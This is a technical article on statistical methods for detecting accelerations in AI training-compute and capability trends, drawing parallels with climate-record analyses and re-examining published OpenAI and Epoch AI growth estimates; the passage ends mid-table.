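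Selecting only a few models makes the estimated growth rate very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated growth of 5.3 times a year for OpenAI's top models, but 10.9 times a year for the five flagship GPT models, with a 90% interval of 4.0 to 62.6. A few unusual models can also distort a fitted trend, as two game-playing systems from the AlphaGo family did in Epoch AI's compute data. If the middle value of the example series came from such a model and was ten times as high, the estimated acceleration would fall from 0.25 to 0.08. If the last value were ten times as high instead, the estimate would rise to 0.49.

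Robust standard errors and bootstraps cannot correct for selection, because both use only the data points that passed the selection rule. If the analyst can describe that rule, simulation can account for its effect. The analyst simulates all the models around a steady trend, applies the rule, and tests the remaining models for acceleration. Repeating this many times gives a false positive rate that includes the effect of selection. Where several rules are defensible, the analyst should run the test under each, as Epoch AI did with four ways of preparing its capability data.

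### Errors in the estimated values

Outsiders often have to estimate training compute from the hardware, the training time or the size of the model and its data. If an estimate is correct to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, its standard deviation is 0.24 OOM. The scatter around the parabola in the example is 0.22 OOM, so errors of this size could explain all of it. When the errors are independent and equally large throughout, they only widen the interval. The residuals already include them, so adding them separately would count them twice.

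If recent estimates are less precise than older ones, the textbook interval is too narrow, because the end points have the most influence on the curvature. If the last value in the example has an error three times as large as the others, the true standard error of the curvature is 1.5 times the reported one, and the p-value is about 0.15. A weighted fit corrects for this if the analyst knows the relative sizes of the errors. A robust formula cannot estimate the scatter of a single point.

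Errors shared across estimates are more dangerous than independent ones. An outsider who assumes that a laboratory uses its chips more efficiently than it does will overestimate the training compute of all its models. The effect on the example series depends on where in the series the affected values fall.

| Error in the recorded compute | Change in the estimated acceleration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
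| All values too high by a factor of two | 0 | None |
| Overestimate grows steadily, on a log scale, from nothing to a factor of two | 0 | Slope too high by 0.075 throughout |
| Last two values too high by a factor of two | +0.09 | Fakes an acceleration |
| Last two values too low by a factor of two | −0.09 | Hides an acceleration |
| Middle three values too high by a factor of two | −0.14 | Hides an acceleration |

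Adding more models from the same laboratory does not average out an error they all share. Resampling individual models also misses this error, because it treats the models as independent. An analyst can instead resample whole laboratories, keeping each one's models together. With only three laboratories, however, one resample in nine contains the same laboratory three times.

### Missing models, release dates and uneven spacing

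The set of models with usable data changes over time. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2024 that its database lacked many models and had no compute estimate for others. If a leading laboratory stops publishing details, its largest models may disappear from the series, which hides an acceleration. If analysts fill the gaps by assuming that growth followed the old trend, that assumption pulls the new points towards the old line. This hides accelerations and slowdowns alike, and makes the scatter look smaller than it is.

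Gaps among smaller models have the opposite effect. A model enters the notable-models database if it meets any of several criteria, such as more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or a state-of-the-art result. Kumar and Manning warn that models far below the frontier are less likely to qualify. Citations also take years to accumulate, so small recent models are probably missing more often than small old ones. This raises the recent average and can create a false acceleration in a trend fitted to all notable models, though it matters little for a series limited to the frontier. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because the database lags releases by some months. Dropping the newest year avoids part of the bias but also removes the data most useful for detecting a recent acceleration.

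Using release dates can mislead in a similar way. Most series use them, but compute growth depends on when laboratories train their models. Suppose compute grows steadily at 0.7 OOM a year, but over two years the delay between training and release falls from eight months to two. The models released in those two years were trained over a period of two and a half years, so the slope measured by release date is 0.88 OOM a year.

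Uneven spacing does not by itself bias a regression that uses the true dates, but it changes how much information each point adds. If misses half a year apart have a correlation of 0.3 and the correlation decays exponentially with time, misses two months apart have a correlation of 0.67, so a cluster of releases in one season contains much less information than its number of points suggests. The lag-one correlation also loses its meaning when the gaps vary, so the analyst has to model correlation as a function of elapsed time. For a random walk, the variance of each step should be proportional to the gap. A test that ignores these differences may count one burst of similar releases as several independent signs of faster growth.

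## How large an acceleration must be before a test can find it

A test may find no acceleration because growth is steady, or because the series is too short and noisy to show one. To judge how much a negative result means, an analyst can work out, before running the test, how large an acceleration must be for the test to detect it.

### The smallest change a series can reveal

Suppose a laboratory tracker has 20 models spread evenly over 5 years, with residual noise of 0.4 OOM, and the analyst tests for a change of slope at the midpoint. The formula for joined lines gives a standard error for that change of 13.9 × 0.4 / (5 × √20) = 0.25 OOM a year.

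To be significant at the 5% level, the estimated change must exceed 1.96 standard errors. A true change of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because half of all estimates fall below the true value. If the true change is another 0.84 standard errors larger, four estimates in five pass. The smallest change that the test finds with 80% power, the usual target, is therefore

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × 0.25 = 0.70 OOM a year

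For a test to find the acceleration, growth would have to rise from 3 to about 15 times a year. If growth started at the 5 times a year that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, it would have to reach about 25 times a year, a slope ratio of 2. The next table varies one feature of the series at a time.

| Series | Standard error (OOM a year) | Change found four times in five | Growth needed after the break, from 3 times a year |
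|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models, 5 years, noise 0.4, central break | 0.25 | 0.69 | 15 times |
| Noise of 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 6.7 times |
| Noise of 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 73 times |
| 40 models in the same 5 years | 0.18 | 0.49 | 9.3 times |
| 40 models over 10 years | 0.09 | 0.25 | 5.3 times |
| 10 models over 2.5 years | 0.70 | 1.96 | 275 times |
| Break one year before the end | 0.48 | 1.36 | 68 times |
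| Break six months before the end | 1.15 | 3.21 | 4,900 times |

These values are optimistic. They assume independent noise and a break date fixed in advance. They also use the normal distribution, while the t distribution for 20 points raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.0. If neighbouring misses have a correlation of 0.3, the detectable change in the first row rises from 0.69 to 0.95. If the noise is independent but the test searches for the break date, using the large-sample threshold for joined lines, the change rises from 0.69 to about 0.85. Correlation and searching together raise it to 1.15, or growth of 43 times a year after the break.

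Smaller accelerations usually go undetected. With a standard error of 0.25 and an earlier slope of 0.7 OOM a year, the test detects a slope ratio of 1.5 only 29% of the time and a ratio of 1.25 only 11% of the time.

When power is this low, statistically significant estimates of the acceleration are also too large on average. At a slope ratio of 1.5, the true change is 0.35 OOM a year, but only estimates above 0.49 reach significance, and those average 0.64, almost twice the true change.

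The example series has less noise than this but only nine points. The standard error of its estimated change is also 0.25, and with six degrees of freedom the multiplier is about 3.4, so the true change must be 0.84 OOM a year for the test to have 80% power. If the true change were equal to the estimated 0.51, the test would detect it only about two times in five. The p-value of 0.09 is therefore little evidence that growth was steady.

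### How long a new acceleration takes to show

Anyone watching for an acceleration wants to know how long they will have to wait after it starts. The standard-error formula can be rearranged to answer this. With *m* models a year, *A* years of data before the break and *B* years after it,

standard error = (1.73σ / √*m*) × (1/*A* + 1/*B*)^1.5

More history reduces 1/*A* but not 1/*B*, so it hardly helps once the earlier period is several times as long as the later one. The table shows how long it takes to reach 80% power with four models a year, five years of earlier data and an earlier slope of 0.7 OOM a year.

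| Slope ratio | Wait with noise of 0.4 OOM | Wait with noise of 0.2 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 years | 20 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 3 | 11 months | 7 months |

Halving the noise shortens the wait as much as doubling the change in slope does. An unlimited history would shorten the wait for a doubling only from 20 months to 15.

### A synthetic experiment on AI capability scores

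*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, suggests that much faster detection is possible. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, choosing the values that best match the observed scores. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

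To test whether the method could detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew the answer:

1. They generated models with capabilities that rise along a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and along a steeper one afterwards. A typical run had 600 models over ten years, with random noise of 0.05 capability units.
2. They generated 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout.
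3. They assigned each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, calculated its scores, and dropped scores too close to 0% or 100%.
4. They fitted the capability model to these scores alone, without access to the true capabilities.
5. They fitted two joined lines, mainly to the frontier models, and let the fit choose the breakpoint.
6. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold. In the paper's application to real data the threshold is 2, and the real ratio of 1.95 falls just short of it.

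The experiment varied the true slope ratio (2, 4 or 8), the noise (from half to four times a baseline) and the share of models that accelerated. With baseline noise and all models accelerating, the procedure detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, and the size of the acceleration made little difference.

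The short delay is plausible because the data are so clean and plentiful. The artificial series has about 60 models a year, and its noise equals less than two months of progress. By comparison, noise of 0.4 OOM in training compute equals about seven months of growth. If the date of the break is known and all 60 models a year are used, the formula above gives a wait of two and a half months to detect a doubling.

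However, Ho and colleagues also ran the procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

Fast detection means little at that false-alarm rate, because a rule that always reported an acceleration would detect every real one immediately. To see how often an alarm would be correct, suppose that one in five of the periods studied contains a real doubling and that the procedure always detects it.

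| False positive rate | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 14% | 64% |
| 38% | 40% |
| 54% | 32% |

At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 40%, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than real. The absence of an alarm would be more informative because, under these assumptions, the procedure never misses an acceleration.

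The high rate probably comes from the detection rule, which compares the slope ratio with a fixed number without accounting for the ratio's uncertainty. A second line fitted to a few months of data can easily be twice as steep as the first by chance. This may also explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little, since noise can push the ratio past 2 even when the true ratio is much lower. If the true ratio is 2, an unbiased estimate falls below 2 about half the time, however much data the analyst has. Dividing the change in slope by its standard error avoids both problems.

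Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure alongside other evidence, as a monitoring tool that flags possible accelerations for further investigation. They call it fairly ad hoc and suggest that methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing might be more reliable. The artificial noise is also simpler than real noise. It is independent and normally distributed, whereas three of the four tests they ran on the real residuals rejected a normal distribution.

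### Testing after every release

An analyst who tests again after every release, and announces an acceleration the first time the p-value falls below 0.05, risks a false positive at each test. The overall false positive rate rises with every test, though more slowly than it would with unrelated series, because the tests share most of their data. The table gives the standard values of this rate for a test of a mean, repeated after each equal batch of new data.

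| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

If the testing never stops, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%. For a change of slope, the early tests overlap less, because each new point adds a lot to the short line fitted after the break. With five years of data before a suspected break and quarterly tests from six months to three years after it, the chance of a false alarm is about 25% after 11 tests. Searching over break dates at each test would raise it further.

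The same problem arises when several analysts each test the latest data once and only the one with a significant result publishes. Readers then see a single test at the 5% level.

To correct for testing the temperature record 432 times, Vera-Valdés simulated records with no acceleration by randomly flipping the signs of the residuals in ten-month blocks, to preserve their correlation. Vera-Valdés then ran all the tests on each simulated record and used the distribution of the largest statistics to set a stricter threshold. In the three data sets that passed it, acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023, late 2023 and mid-2024.

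### Sequential methods and their cost in delay

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. Their usual solution is alpha spending, where alpha is the permitted false positive rate. The analyst decides in advance how much of the 5% to use by each stage, then sets the threshold for each test to keep the total chance of a false positive up to that point within that amount.

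The two classic schedules divide the allowed false-positive probability very differently among the tests. The table gives the number of standard errors each schedule requires at each of five equally spaced tests.

| Test | Same threshold each time | Strict early, lenient late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

A constant threshold of 2.41 raises the detectable change at any one test by 16%, from 0.69 to 0.81 OOM a year in the series of 20 models. In the earlier example of a doubling with noise of 0.4 OOM, the wait rises from 20 months to 23. The other schedule raises the detectable change by only 3% at the last test, but it can find only very large accelerations at the first.

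AI trackers have no planned last test, so an analyst can halve the significance level each time, testing at 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however many tests are run. The threshold rises with each test, and the first four are 2.24, 2.50, 2.73 and 2.95 standard errors. The schedule is somewhat stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between tests. Testing once a year rather than after every release makes the threshold rise more slowly.

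A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, takes a different approach. Factories use it to detect small, lasting changes in a production process. The analyst divides each new point's distance above the old trend by the noise, to get *z*, and updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + *z* − *k*)

The allowance *k*, often 0.5, makes the total drift back to zero while growth is steady. The chart gives an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, independent noise causes a false alarm about once in 340 points on average. Suppose training compute growth doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 OOM a year, with noise of 0.4 OOM and four models a year. Successive models then lie 0.44, 0.88, 1.31, 1.75 and 2.19 noise units above the old line. Ignoring scatter, the total passes 4 at the fifth model, 15 months after the change. A lower *h* would give an earlier alarm but cause more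 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old line exactly, and in a short series that assumption alone can cause an alarm. Suppose the analyst fits a line to the first five values of the example series and uses the chart on the last four. The line has a slope of 0.56 OOM a year and residual noise of 0.23 OOM. The chart's total stays at 0 after the first new value, then rises to 1.5, 2.2 and 5.9, so the last value sets off the alarm. But a line fitted to five points is very uncertain two years later. The last value is 1.0 OOM above the line, which is 4.3 times the noise but only 1.95 times the standard error of the prediction.

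The remedy is to refit the line before each new value and divide each miss by the correct standard error of its prediction. If growth is steady and the noise is independent, these misses are also independent. With the noise level still at 0.23, the total for the example series then reaches only 2.6, well below the limit. But the refitted line gradually adjusts to any real acceleration, so this version of the chart detects it more slowly.

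### Calibrating a test by simulation

No table of thresholds covers a search over dates, repeated tests, a frontier rule and correlated noise all at once. Simulation can handle any procedure that an analyst can write down as a program:

1. Fit a steady trend to the real series, and estimate the size and autocorrelation of the noise.
2. Generate several thousand artificial series around that trend, with the same dates as the real one and no acceleration. If the real series keeps only frontier models, generate the others too and apply the same rule.
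3. Run the complete procedure on each artificial series, including every date searched, every repeated test and every alternative model. Record the largest statistic.
4. Use the value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed as the threshold for the real series.
5. Add an acceleration of known size to the artificial series and run the procedure again. The share of series that pass the threshold is the power, and the time of the first alarm gives the delay.
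6. Repeat everything with other plausible noise levels and autocorrelations, and report how much the threshold moves.

The analyst has to fix the procedure before step 3. If they would have tried a quadratic after joined lines failed, the simulation must do the same. Using more artificial series makes the estimates more precise. An estimated false positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 series and 0.2 points with 10,000.

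Ho and colleagues had already developed most of this method. They still needed to raise the threshold until the false positive rate fell to 5%, then measure the detection delay again. Because their false positive rate varied with the noise, no single slope ratio would work as the threshold at every noise level. The delay at a 5% rate would be longer than two to three months, but their published results do not show by how much.

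### The same dispute in climate records

Climate researchers disagree over whether global warming has sped up since the 1970s, and they have far more data than anyone who studies AI trends. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) examined four records of annual global temperature from 1850 or 1880 to 2023. The researchers fitted piecewise linear trends with autocorrelated noise, both with and without jumps between segments. They found one change of trend in each record, in the 1960s or early 1970s, and none later. When they ignored autocorrelation, they found several changes after 1970 with the same kind of model, including an acceleration in 2012.

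They then tested for one change of slope since 1970, using a simulation much like the recipe above. For HadCRUT, a temperature record from the UK's Hadley Centre and Climatic Research Unit, they generated 100,000 artificial series with steady warming. The largest test statistic across the possible break dates exceeded 3.11 in 5% of these series. In the real record, the largest was 1.53, for a break in 2012. That value would not have been significant even if the break date had been fixed in advance, which lowers the threshold to 2.01.

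The estimated warming rate had nevertheless risen by 53%, from 0.019 to 0.029°C a year. The increase would have been statistically significant only if the later rate had reached 0.039°C a year, 107% above the earlier one. Beaulieu and colleagues also calculated the increase needed for other starting dates and for records that continue into the future.

| Start of the surge | Increase needed with data to 2024 | Increase needed with data to 2040 |
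|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 55% |
| 2008 | 75% | 39% |
| 2010 | 84% | 39% |

For a surge in warming that began in 2015, the estimated increase would have to reach 133% to be detectable by 2024. A true surge of that size would be found only about half the time. For 80% power, it would have to be roughly a quarter larger. Beaulieu and colleagues therefore concluded only that the record was too short to show a change, not that warming had been steady.

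The noise in HadCRUT's annual temperatures is large compared with their trend, equal to about five years of warming, but the record since 1970 has 54 values. By the slope-change formula, a test on that record could detect a slope ratio of about 1.5 at its midpoint with 80% power. For the series of 20 AI models, the ratio would have to be 2.

### What removing known noise changed

Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf's *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* reached the opposite conclusion by making the data less noisy. Much of the year-to-year variation in global temperature comes from El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output, all of which scientists measure separately. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted a smooth trend to five temperature records, estimated how the remaining variation followed these three factors, and subtracted the estimated effects, repeating these steps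 until the results settled.

They applied two tests to the data since 1970. One fitted a quadratic, and the other fitted two joined lines, searching for the best break date and using simulations to set the significance thresholds. On the original data, neither test reached 95% confidence, even with 2024 included. On the adjusted data, the quadratic showed acceleration with more than 98% confidence in all five records, and the joined lines showed a break in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence. The estimated warming rate since the break is 0.34 to 0.42°C a decade.

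The result depends partly on the last two years. Without 2023 and 2024, only two of the five adjusted records still reached 95% confidence with joined lines. Foster and Rahmstorf argue that these years are not just outliers, because the adjustment had already lowered the 2024 temperature to allow for El Niño. Removing two years also shortens the part of the record after the break, which lowers the test's power even if those years are typical.

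Critics have focused on the adjustment. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as if the natural effects were known exactly. Robert Lund, who co-wrote the 2024 study, raised the same objection in Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* and maintained that there was no statistical evidence of an acceleration. Zeke Hausfather of Berkeley Earth told Live Science that researchers widely agree that an acceleration is detectable, but that it is unclear how much of the past decade's extra warming is natural variability.

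*Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series* (Triacca and Pasini, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a different problem. The noise model used for the quadratic left autocorrelation in the monthly residuals, including a seasonal pattern. With a more flexible noise model and a largest-F test, Triacca and Pasini still found a break in 2013 or 2014 in all five adjusted records, with p-values below 0.01. In the original data, only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05. Their check addresses the concern about autocorrelation but not the one about the adjustment, because it uses the same adjusted data.

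Vera-Valdés comes closer to doing so by estimating the trend and the effects of El Niño and the sun in one regression, so the standard error of the acceleration includes the uncertainty in those effects. In a single test on data to 2025, the quadratic term was still significant in all five records, with thresholds of 2.5 to 2.6 standard errors to allow for autocorrelation. The evidence for an acceleration in the adjusted trend is therefore fairly convincing, although it is significant in only three records after correcting for repeated testing.

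The same approach could help with AI series. If known factors explain half the variance of the noise in the series of 20 models, the noise falls from 0.4 to 0.28 OOM and the detectable change falls from 0.69 to 0.49 OOM a year. Collecting twice as many models over the same period would reduce the detectable change by the same amount. Better compute estimates are the simplest way to reduce noise, because they need no adjustment. An analyst could also control for lasting differences between laboratories, or replace release dates with training dates.

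But 20 models can support only a few controls, while the climate regressions have 672 monthly values. The factors also need to be measured independently of the trend, and chosen before the test so that choosing them doesn't become another search. El Niño makes a good control because it goes up and down without following the long-term trend. The share of models that use reasoning has mostly gone up since 2024, so controlling for it could remove the acceleration the analyst is trying to find.

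## Training compute: what the tests have shown

Analysts have reported three changes in the growth of training compute: an acceleration around 2010, a jump to much larger models around 2016 and a slowdown around 2018. The acceleration is clear in data sets that go back far enough. The jump and the slowdown are less certain, because their size depends heavily on two Go-playing systems DeepMind built in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

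### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year, or a slope of 1.06 OOM a year. The chart behind the claim, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, which used 300,000 times as much compute.

OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, count 15 systems in the sample. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations in the model. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor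 of two or three, and gave no confidence interval for the growth rate.

The estimate depends mostly on the two ends of the chart. Training compute grew by a factor of 300,000 in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which by itself gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, so anything unusual about AlphaGo Zero affects the estimated growth rate.

OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012 to its post. Compute had doubled about every two years across these systems, and OpenAI claimed that growth had since accelerated, with the later slope about 7 times the earlier one. It did not test for the date of the change, and it aimed only to get the older estimates to the right order of magnitude.

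Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. The rate did not last. At a 3.4-month doubling time, compute would have grown about 600-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, but a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, found that it grew only 1.5-fold.

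### Three eras of machine learning

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each had to involve learning, report experiments, advance the state of the art and meet a notability test. These criteria are hard to apply to new systems, so the researchers subjectively chose the systems from 2020 onwards.

They dated the start of the deep-learning era to 2010 based on the history of the field, including the spread of training on graphics chips, and checked the result using 2012 as the start instead. They calculated the intervals with a bootstrap that also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. The slopes below are calculated from their doubling times.

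| Period and models | Number of models | Slope (OOM a year) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009, all | 19 | 0.17 | 21.3 (16.2–31.3) |
| 2010–2022, all | 98 | 0.65 | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) |
| 1952–2011, all | 26 | 0.18 | 19.6 (15.6–25.0) |
| 2012–2022, all | 91 | 0.63 | 5.7 (4.9–6.7) |
| 2016–2022, large-scale | 19 | 0.34 | 10.7 (7.9–25.6) |
| 2016–2022, others | 60 | 0.61 | 5.9 (4.4–7.9) |

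The acceleration around 2010 is far too large for scatter to explain. The slope rose by 0.48 OOM/year, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 0.045 for this change. The change would be significant even if autocorrelation made the true standard error four times as large. Moving the date of the change by two years hardly affects the result.

The evidence for a jump around 2016 is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then set a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average to match their selection. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 lengthened the large-scale models' doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But any rule that picks the models furthest above their neighbours will produce an upper group, even from a single scattered trend, so the small change in doubling time does not show that the group is real. Sevilla and colleagues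 were themselves not confident in the distinction.

They could reproduce OpenAI's result. In their data, 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017 give a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2. The 62 models after that give 4.5 months. A single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either period alone. This can happen because the separate lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at 10²¹ operations, and the later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹. Typical training runs are unlikely to have suddenly shrunk by a factor of 20. Cutting the series just after several very large game-playing systems probably made the earlier line too steep.

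### Epoch AI's 2024 re-analysis

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024. It estimated that training compute grew 4.1 times a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, close to the 4.4 times found in the 2022 data. For models published since February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held, but this wider interval is also consistent with the slope on a log scale having fallen by almost three-quarters or risen by two-thirds.

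Epoch AI then compared a straight line on the log scale with joined lines, lines with a jump and a hyperbola. It searched for the break date with the lowest BIC, requiring at least ten models on each side, and repeated the fits in 1,000 bootstrap samples. The table gives the results for joined lines. A negative change in BIC favours the break. Epoch AI labels the ranges as 90% intervals in its tables but calls them 80% intervals in the accompanying text.

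| Series | Growth per year, one line | Growth per year after the break | Break date | Change in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 4.1 | 5.6 (3.9 to 107,494) | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) | +6.2 |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 5.3 | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) | −37.9 |
| Ten largest, without them | 5.3 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) | −20.9 |
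| All notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5 | 6.5 (1.5 to 11,223) | Sep 2019 (Jun 2018 to Nov 2023) | +10.5 |
| Ten largest language models since June 2017 | 10.0 | 5.0 (3.1 to 7.3) | Jun 2020 (Apr 2019 to Dec 2021) | −14.9 |

For all notable models, the best-fitting break is an acceleration. Its p-value in a chi-squared test was 0.011, which would be significant if the break date had been fixed in advance, but the straight line has the better BIC. The upper limit on growth, 107,494 times a year, comes from bootstrap samples in which the break falls near the end of the data and the line after it is fitted to only a handful of models. Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

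Growth in training compute among the ten largest models probably slowed, though this is less certain than the BIC scores suggest. With the AlphaGo systems excluded, adding a break to the trend lowers BIC by 21, which corresponds to a gain in fit of about 30 before the penalty for two more parameters. Lund and Shi's threshold is about 7 for a break between joined lines when its date is chosen by searching. By the rough rule for autocorrelation, a lag-one correlation of 0.5 would cut the gain to 10, still above the threshold, but a correlation of 0.7 would cut it to about 5. The trend with a break scored better in every bootstrap sample, but the bootstrap drew models one at a time, which ignores this correlation.

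Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small for the hardware of the time, so developers could scale them up quickly on clusters that were easy to assemble. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Growth in language-model compute slowed later, around 2020, when the largest language models caught up with the largest models of any kind. Before then, it had grown well over 5 times a year, partly because the field was small and still catching up.

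Results for single companies are much noisier. Epoch AI checked whether the large Gemini Ultra model marked an acceleration at Google DeepMind. BIC strongly favoured a break in January 2018, but estimated growth after the break was 3.5 times a year if the two lines had to meet there and 5.2 times if a jump was allowed. A single straight line gave 4.9 times a year. The fits with a break also predicted held-out models slightly worse than the single line did, so Epoch AI kept the single line.

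### How two models turn fast growth into a slowdown

If AlphaGo Zero used two-thirds as much compute as GPT-3, it used about 30 times as much as GNMT, a Google translation system. Outside the AlphaGo family, GNMT used the most compute of any earlier model in Epoch AI's data. An invented series illustrates how two such models affect a fitted trend. In this series, compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, with one value every half-year and no scatter, except that two neighbouring values are 1.5 orders of magnitude (about 30 times) above the trend.

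| Position of the two high values | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|
| Last two values of a five-year series | 8.8 times |
| First two values of a five-year series | 2.8 times |
| Middle of a ten-year series, one line | 5.0 times |
| Middle of a ten-year series, lines joined at the midpoint | About 7 times before, about 3.5 times after |

The real estimates follow this pattern. The two AlphaGo systems came at the end of OpenAI's 2018 series, where they helped to produce an estimate of very fast growth, 11.5 times a year. They came early in the large-scale series that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022, where they helped to produce a reported slowdown, with growth of about 2.3 times a year. In Epoch AI's series from 2010 to 2024, they are near the middle. There they barely affect a single fitted line, but in a fit with a break they reduce the estimated growth after the break from 4.2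 to 3.3 times a year.

Removing the AlphaGo systems makes the slowdown Epoch AI reported smaller but does not reverse it. The figure of 3.3 also depends on forcing the lines to meet. With the AlphaGo systems included, lines with a jump between them fit better than joined lines (their BIC is 6 points lower) and give recent growth of 4.4 times a year (interval 3.7 to 5.3). Without those systems, the two shapes fit about equally well, and the lines with a jump give 4.8 times a year (interval 3.8 to 6.0).

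Epoch AI excluded the two systems from its preferred estimate because they are not typical of modern machine learning. They learned to play one game, and most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. There is also a statistical case for excluding them. Sevilla and colleagues found that a line explained 66% of the variation among record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 with the two systems included, and 93% without them. Excluding them also increased the number of records from seven to nine, because AlphaGo Zero had kept several later models from counting as records.

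One argument against removing DeepMind's models is that DeepMind did spend the compute, and a series meant to show the largest training runs should include them. Epoch AI also removed the models after seeing how far they lay from the trend, and a better fit does not justify deleting the points that fit worst. The claim that the models are unusual has also weakened, because developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

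A rule for excluding models is easier to defend if it doesn't name particular ones. Limiting the series to language models removes AlphaGo and every other game-playing system, and an analyst could adopt that rule before looking at how much compute those systems used. Otherwise, the fair approach is to report the results both with and without the excluded models.

The compute estimates are also in doubt. In a later table, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 300 times less than the comparison with GPT-3 implies, without explaining the difference. One possible reason is that the lower figure leaves out the simulated games. With that figure, AlphaGo Zero is no outlier, and the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero becomes 5.8 months instead of 3.3.

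### Checking the growth rates against later models

Epoch AI also checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ operations, May 2020) to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table gives its projections for growth of 4 and 5 times a year, along with projections calculated the same way for the other rates above. Values are in units of 10²⁴ operations.

| Assumed growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
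|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (large-scale models, 2022) | 3 | 6 |
| 3.3 times (with AlphaGo, joined lines) | 8 | 20 |
| 4 times | 10 | 40 |
| 5 times | 30 | 80 |
| 11.5 times (OpenAI, 2018) | 280 | 1,700 |
| Epoch AI's estimates of actual compute | 20 | 50 |

The projections clearly favour growth of 4 to 5 times a year over both OpenAI's rate and the slow growth of the large-scale era. They are a weaker test of whether growth is 3.3 or 4 times a year, since an error of a factor of two or three in one estimate could account for the difference. Epoch AI also knew the outcomes when it chose the starting model. When applied only to data from before GPT-3, its methods gave growth of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 times for the largest. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have projected anything from 8 to 67 for GPT-4.

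### Current estimates and their parts

Recent estimates of growth in training compute are close to those of 2024. For notable models since 2010, Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.4 times a year, and its regression table, which uses models published up to September 2025, gives 4.7 times. For frontier language models since 2020, defined here as the five largest at release, its November 2026 dashboard gives 5 times a year. The start date matters because Epoch AI had dated the slowdown in language models to the same year.

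A separate Epoch AI analysis splits the growth since 2018 into parts, using 63 models that were among the ten largest at release. The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Component | Growth per year | Share of the growth on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times (1.50–1.91) | 41% |
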